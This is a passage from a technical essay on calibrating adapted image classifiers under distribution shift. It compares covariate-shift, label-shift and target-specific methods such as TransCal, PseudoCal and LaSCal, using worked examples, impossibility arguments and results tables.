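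The clearest improvements come from changing how the prompts adapt, as O-TPT and a newer objective did in the comparison with TPT reported earlier. Both change training, so their results don't show whether a label-free temperature would have worked as well. Fitting an oracle temperature to TPT's outputs would help to answer this. If it brought the ECE close to that of the newer objectives, most of TPT's calibration error would come from the scale of its logits, and it would be worth looking for a post-hoc method that could find the temperature without labels.

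## Is calibration under shift a covariate-shift problem or a target-specific one?

CPCS and TransCal calibrate the model for clip art using errors measured on labelled photographs, while PseudoCal uses signs of the model's errors on the clip art itself. The papers that introduced these methods also disagree about whether calibration under shift is a covariate-shift problem or a target-specific one.

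### The two positions

Park and colleagues treat calibration under shift as a covariate-shift problem. The target has a different mix of inputs, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, two hospitals may have different patient populations. If a given scan has the same label probabilities in both, labelled scans from one hospital are evidence about the other. Park and colleagues also assume bounded importance weights, so every kind of target input has to occur reasonably often in the source.

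Wang and colleagues also assume covariate shift. They mention label shift as the main alternative but consider covariate shift more natural in recognition tasks. This is reasonable, since a picture of a chair shows a chair whichever dataset it belongs to. Under this assumption, the remaining difficulty is estimating the weights with little bias and noise.

Hu and colleagues distinguish two difficulties, the missing target labels and the shift between domains. They treat calibration as an unsupervised problem within the target domain, which leaves only the missing labels to deal with. They object that importance weighting may be unreliable when the covariate shift is severe or the class frequencies change. Importance weighting also requires source data and extra training to estimate the weights.

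Penso and Goldberger take a middle position. They criticise weighting methods for using the target images only to train a discriminator, although the model's confidence on those images is known. But their own method, UTDC, still takes its pattern of bin accuracies from labelled source images.

PseudoCal also depends on the source. It needs no source images, but its pseudo-labels come from a model trained with source labels. The disagreement is therefore about what a developer can safely carry over from the source to the target.

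### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose an adapted model has a confidence of 80% on each of 1,000 clip-art images. Either 800 or 500 of its predictions could be right, depending on the unseen clip-art labels. The model, the labelled photographs and the clip-art images would be the same in both cases.

The model is perfectly calibrated in the 80% world and 30 points overconfident in the 50% world. If it has 65 classes and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 64, the oracle temperature is 1 in the 80% world and 1.33 in the 50% world.

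Every label-free method gives the same result in both worlds because it uses the same data, which does not include the clip-art labels. The discriminator's weights depend on the images, ATC's estimate on the confidences, and PseudoCal's temperature on the model's predictions for blended images.

If the corrected confidence is $q$, the calibration errors in the two worlds add up to

$$|q-0.8|+|q-0.5|\ge0.3.$$

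At least one of the errors is therefore 15 points or more. A developer could choose $q=0.65$ and be wrong by 15 points in both worlds, and no label-free method can guarantee a smaller error, even with a million more unlabelled images. A method can do better only with an assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

### What the impossibility results prove

Garg and colleagues prove a more general result about accuracy. Even if the developer knows the exact distributions of labelled source images and unlabelled target images, they can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift uniquely determine the probability of each label given each target image.

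The proof uses two classes, such as chairs and lamps. If two different sets of label probabilities, A and B, are both consistent with the data, we can choose a classifier that predicts "lamp" wherever chairs are more likely under A than under B, and "chair" wherever they are less likely. This classifier makes more mistakes under A than under B, but the available data can't determine which set is true.

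The result also applies to calibration. If a method could guarantee perfect calibration on the target, the corrected model's mean confidence would equal its accuracy. The method would therefore determine accuracy from unlabelled data, which is impossible without further assumptions.

The condition "arbitrary classifier" matters because a particular classifier can have the same accuracy under both sets of probabilities. For example, its predictions could be right on 90% of one half of the images and 70% of the other under set A, and the reverse under set B, giving 80% accuracy under both. The theorem therefore does not rule out methods that work well on the networks people train in practice. ATC's good results on natural shifts suggest that such networks make mistakes in fairly regular ways, but adaptation might change that.

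Garg and colleagues also conclude that no method can work for every kind of shift. Covariate shift and label shift are enough to show why. Suppose the source contains 50 lamps, 25 tall and 25 wide, and 50 wide chairs. A model labels every tall object "lamp" and every wide object "chair", so it is right on 75% of the source. In the unlabelled target, 40% of the objects are tall and 60% are wide.

| | Under covariate shift | Under label shift |
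|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | Two-thirds of wide objects are chairs | Half of lamps are wide |
| Share of lamps in the target | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy on tall objects | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on wide objects | 67% | 33% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The two assumptions disagree even about whether the model has become more or less accurate, though they start from the same data.

(Garg and colleagues illustrate the point with two overlapping bell curves and state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. That is too strong, because the last step of their derivation has a sign error. If the source classes are equally common and the decision boundary lies halfway between them, both assumptions give the same error. The general conclusion still holds, since it needs only some classifiers for which the errors differ.)

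Adaptation faces a similar limit. Labelled source data and unlabelled target data aren't enough to find the best target classifier without further assumptions, as Garg and colleagues note, citing earlier work that includes Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility theorems (2010). *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) likewise calls domain adaptation underspecified unless some assumption relates the two domains. A developer who expects adaptation to improve accuracy is therefore already relying on such an assumption, though it may not be strong enough for calibration.

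*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists assumptions that other researchers have used to estimate performance without labels. Some assume that the class frequencies are known. Others assume that the classifier is already calibrated on the unlabelled data, which doesn't help when calibration is the goal.

### Covariate shift in images and in features

If covariate shift holds and the source contains every kind of target image, correctly weighted source labels determine the model's calibration on the target. When the source is photographs and the target is clip art, covariate shift is plausible for the images themselves, but hardly any photograph looks like clip art, so the weights are useless. The network's features overlap much more between the two domains, but covariate shift may not hold for them.

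Suppose the features record an object's outline but not its details, so the classifier cannot tell a stool from a side table. Among source images with this outline, 80% show stools, but in the target only 50% do. Each image has the same correct label in both domains, so covariate shift holds for the images. It fails for the features, because the probability of "stool" given the outline falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If the outline is equally common in both domains, a discriminator that uses these features gives those images a weight of 1. The estimated accuracy then stays at 80% although the true accuracy is 50%, as in the 50% world above.

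Garg and colleagues show that working with features is safe if the features contain all the label-relevant information in the image and the label probabilities given the features match across the domains. Alignment doesn't ensure either condition. It trains the network to discard whatever distinguishes the domains, which may include details that distinguish the classes.

The earlier one-dimensional problem, in which alignment led the classifier to mislabel every target point, is an extreme case. Park and colleagues describe their feature alignment as a heuristic for keeping the weights bounded. The alignment may do this and still break the assumption that makes the weights useful.

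### Label shift

Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the inputs within each class look the same. During a flu outbreak, for instance, more patients have flu, but its symptoms do not change.

Even a perfectly calibrated source model then needs correcting. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example with two classes that are equally common in the source but make up 20% and 80% of the target. If $w_k$ is the frequency of class $k$ in the target divided by its frequency in the source, Bayes' rule gives

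$$p_t(k\mid x)=\frac{w_k\,p_s(k\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_s(j\mid x)}.$$

The weights here are 0.4 and 1.6. An input with a 50% chance of belonging to each class in the source has an 80% chance of belonging to the more common class in the target. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that if the original model isn't calibrated on the source, the best correction combines ordinary source calibration with an adjustment for the new class frequencies.

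A developer can often estimate these frequencies without target labels. In the lamp example, the model predicts "lamp" for half of the source lamps and none of the source chairs. It predicts "lamp" for 40% of the target objects, so under label shift 80% of the target objects must be lamps. This works only if the model's predictions differ between classes. If it predicted "lamp" for half of the lamps and half of the chairs, its predictions would contain no information about the class frequencies.

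### How LaSCal works

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, use these class weights to choose a temperature. Their method needs labelled source images, unlabelled target images and a fixed model:

1. Estimate the weight $\hat w_k$ of each class from the model's source mistakes and its target predictions.
2. Choose a candidate temperature and compute the model's probability for every class on every image.
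3. For each class, divide the images into 15 bins according to that probability.
4. Estimate how often the class really occurs among the target images in each bin.
5. Compare these frequencies with the model's probabilities and average the squared differences over images and classes.
6. Repeat for other temperatures and keep the one with the smallest average.

For class $k$ and bin $b$, the estimate in the fourth step is

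$$\hat P_t(y=k\mid b)=\frac{\hat w_k\,P_s(y=k,\,b)}{P_t(b)}.$$

The numerator contains the share of source images that belong to class $k$ and fall in the bin. The denominator is the share of target images in the bin, which can be computed without labels. The formula works if the images in each class look the same in both domains, because a fixed model then gives each class the same distribution of probabilities in both.

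In the lamp example, chairs have a weight of 0.4. Wide chairs make up 50% of the source, and wide objects make up 60% of the target, so the estimated frequency of chairs among wide target objects is $0.4\times0.5/0.6=0.33$. A model calibrated on the source would give these objects a 67% probability of being chairs. The estimate correctly reveals the error, but no temperature can fix it, because the model's prediction should change to "lamp".

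### LaSCal's results

Popordanoska and colleagues took networks trained on sources with unequal class frequencies and tested them on targets in which all classes were equally common. On CIFAR, the rarest source class had a tenth as many images as the most common one. The Amazon task predicts star ratings from reviews, and iWildCam identifies animals in photographs from camera traps. The table shows calibration error summed over all classes, averaged over four networks and multiplied by 100, so values are comparable only within a row. EM-BCTS calibrates on source labels before estimating the class weights.

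| Data | No correction | Source temperature | CPCS | TransCal | EM-BCTS | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 56.4 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 19.7 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| iWildCam | 19.4 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

(The paper prints 19.19 for the uncorrected Amazon models, but the four results average 19.69.)

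LaSCal has a lower average error than the source temperature on all four datasets, but it is clearly the best method only on CIFAR-100, and that result is doubtful. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that LaSCal's temperatures there were much higher than those of related methods, and they suspect that the optimisation is the cause. A very high temperature gives every class a probability close to 1/100, which matches the class frequencies of a balanced target. If two-thirds of the images of each class still rank in the top bin for that class, such a model would score about 5.8 on this measure, close to LaSCal's 5.9. Its confidence would be useless, so LaSCal's low error on CIFAR-100 may not mean that the model is well calibrated in the ordinary sense.

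On the Amazon task, Popordanoska and colleagues also report the ordinary ECE of one network, which was 19.1% without correction, 3.5% with the source temperature and 2.8% with LaSCal. The source temperature, which does not correct for the shift, achieved most of the reduction.

On images of lymph-node tissue, the estimate of calibration error stayed close to the true error as the ratio of healthy to tumour images changed from 5:1 to 1:4, though it became noisier. It needed about 4,000 images to be accurate, and with 1,000 it was too high. The weights can also be unreliable for rare classes.

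LaSCal beat a temperature fitted on source data when the Amazon reviews came from new users or the animal photographs from new locations. This is encouraging because the label-shift assumption doesn't strictly hold in these cases, but none of the models had been adapted to the target.

Label shift poorly describes the change from photographs to clip art. Under label shift, the model would be as accurate on clip-art chairs as on photographed ones, and likewise for every other class. Overall accuracy could fall only if difficult classes became more common.

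### Can a developer check the assumptions?

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. If a discriminator separates the two domains almost perfectly, the source doesn't cover the target well enough for reliable weighting. Label shift also limits what the target can look like. In the lamp example, at most half of the target objects could be tall, even if all were lamps, so a target with 70% tall objects would rule out label shift.

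These checks can't confirm the assumptions. Even if the source covers the target perfectly, the label probabilities may have changed, and a target with 40% tall objects is consistent with both columns of the earlier table.

The assumptions behind PseudoCal and UTDC are even harder to check. For PseudoCal, a developer without target labels can see whether clip-art images form clusters in feature space, but not whether each cluster contains the class that the model predicts. Testing UTDC's assumption that one accuracy ratio holds for all confidence bins also requires target labels, which Penso and Goldberger had only because they used a benchmark.

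Being impossible to verify doesn't make the target-based assumptions less likely to be true, and they can still lead to good results on most tasks. But good benchmark results are then the main reason to trust them, so the benchmarks need to resemble the developer's own problem.

### Partial-set adaptation as a test

Hu and colleagues present partial-set adaptation, where the target lacks some source classes, as a case of label shift. They say CPCS and TransCal can't handle label shift. They tested the partial-set setting on Office-Home with three adaptation methods. All values are ECE in percent.

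| Adaptation method | No correction | Source temperature | CPCS | TransCal | Ensemble | PseudoCal | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATDOC | 19.4 | 15.5 | 19.4 | 8.3 | 13.8 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| MCC | 14.0 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 6.5 | 11.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| PADA | 11.1 | 9.4 | 23.0 | 20.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Average | 14.8 | 11.1 | 19.2 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |

PseudoCal has by far the lowest average calibration error, while CPCS makes calibration worse. These results support using PseudoCal in practice, but they are weaker evidence for choosing between the covariate-shift and target-specific framings than the averages make them appear.

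Missing classes don't necessarily violate the covariate-shift assumption. If every image has one clear label, removing all the lamps from the target changes the mix of images but not the label of any image that remains. The correct importance weight for photographs of lamps is then zero. Weighting should in principle handle this part of the shift, so its failure must have another cause, such as poor weights or the change in visual style.

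TransCal's poor average comes mostly from PADA. With ATDOC and MCC, its error is within two points of PseudoCal's and lower than in the closed-set version of Office-Home, where it was 14.7% with ATDOC and 7.6% with MCC. PseudoCal's error is higher than its closed-set values of 4.1% and 3.5%. If the missing classes were the main problem for covariate-shift methods, one would expect the opposite pattern.

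The PADA models were the least overconfident before correction, so TransCal may have lowered their confidence too far, as it seems to have done on DomainNet. PseudoCal also did poorly on PADA when the target was product pictures, raising the ECE from 9.2% to 10.8%, whereas the source temperature lowered it to 6.2%.

A cleaner test would change class frequencies and style in separate experiments. LaSCal should do well when only the class frequencies change, and comparing PseudoCal's results across the two experiments would show which kind of change it handles.

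### Which view fits which shift?

Supporters of the covariate-shift view can reply that their assumption is explicit and supports a proof, whereas no comparable theorem covers PseudoCal. Labelled data can also reveal mistakes that unlabelled target data can't. Suppose a diagnostic model confidently misreads scans of patients with metal implants, and a new hospital has more of these patients. Labelled scans from the old hospital show the errors directly, but blending the new scans might not, because the model could keep its wrong prediction after blending.

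Hu and colleagues can reply that a proof is of little use when its conditions don't hold, and that PseudoCal has calibrated adapted models much better than CPCS and TransCal have.

Both replies are convincing for the kind of shift they describe. Covariate shift is the better framing when familiar kinds of input occur in new proportions, as with the two hospitals, and the source contains enough of each kind. Label shift is better when the classes look the same but their frequencies change, as in an outbreak. For a new medium or visual style, the target-specific framing seems more useful, because source images provide little direct evidence about the mistakes a model will make on the target.

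Real shifts often combine these changes. A new hospital may have older patients, more cases of a disease and a different scanner. No assumption discussed here covers all three, and a developer who chooses one can't tell from unlabelled scans how much error the changes it leaves out will cause.

### What a few target labels would change

A few labels can distinguish between worlds that unlabelled data can't. Suppose a developer labels 50 random clip-art images in the earlier example. The model should get about 40 right in the 80% world and 25 right in the 50% world. A developer who chooses the 80% world when the model gets at least 33 right, and the 50% world otherwise, would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either world.

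Fitting a temperature takes somewhat more labels. The earlier two-class model has a margin of 4, an accuracy of 70% and a correct temperature of 4.7. Its fitted confidence equals its accuracy on the labelled sample, so the standard error of that confidence is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/n}$ with $n$ labels.

| Labelled target images | Standard error of the confidence (points) | Temperatures within one standard error |
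|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | 3.4 to 7.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 4.0 to 5.7 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 4.2 to 5.3 |

As a rough guide, 100 to 200 random labels are enough to fit one temperature. The average error is about 0.8 times the standard error, so 200 labels would typically put the confidence within 2.6 points of the correct value. On Office-Home, the oracle temperature leaves an ECE of 2.2%, and adding the 2.6 points gives 4.8%, slightly below PseudoCal's 5.2%. Real models may need fewer labels, because their confidence varies between images and explains some of the variation in correctness.

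One of the accuracy estimators used with UTDC, the regression on altered images, was off by an average of 3.3 points on Office-Home. For a model with 70% accuracy, labelling about 120 randomly chosen target images would give an equally accurate estimate without any assumption about how the domains are related.

For everyday objects, one person could label that many images in an hour or less. A hospital might need a specialist for each scan, or have to wait months for a confirmed diagnosis, so label-free methods would still be valuable there. Even 50 labels could help check such a method. After PseudoCal, models adapted with BNM still had an average ECE of 16% on clip art. If they were overconfident throughout, 50 labels would usually reveal a gap of that size.

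The developer has to choose the labelled images at random from the target, because labelling only clear or confident examples would make the model look more accurate than it is. The count also applies only to a single temperature. Fitting a separate temperature for each of Office-Home's 65 classes, with 100 labels per class, would take 6,500 labels, more than the clip-art domain is likely to contain.
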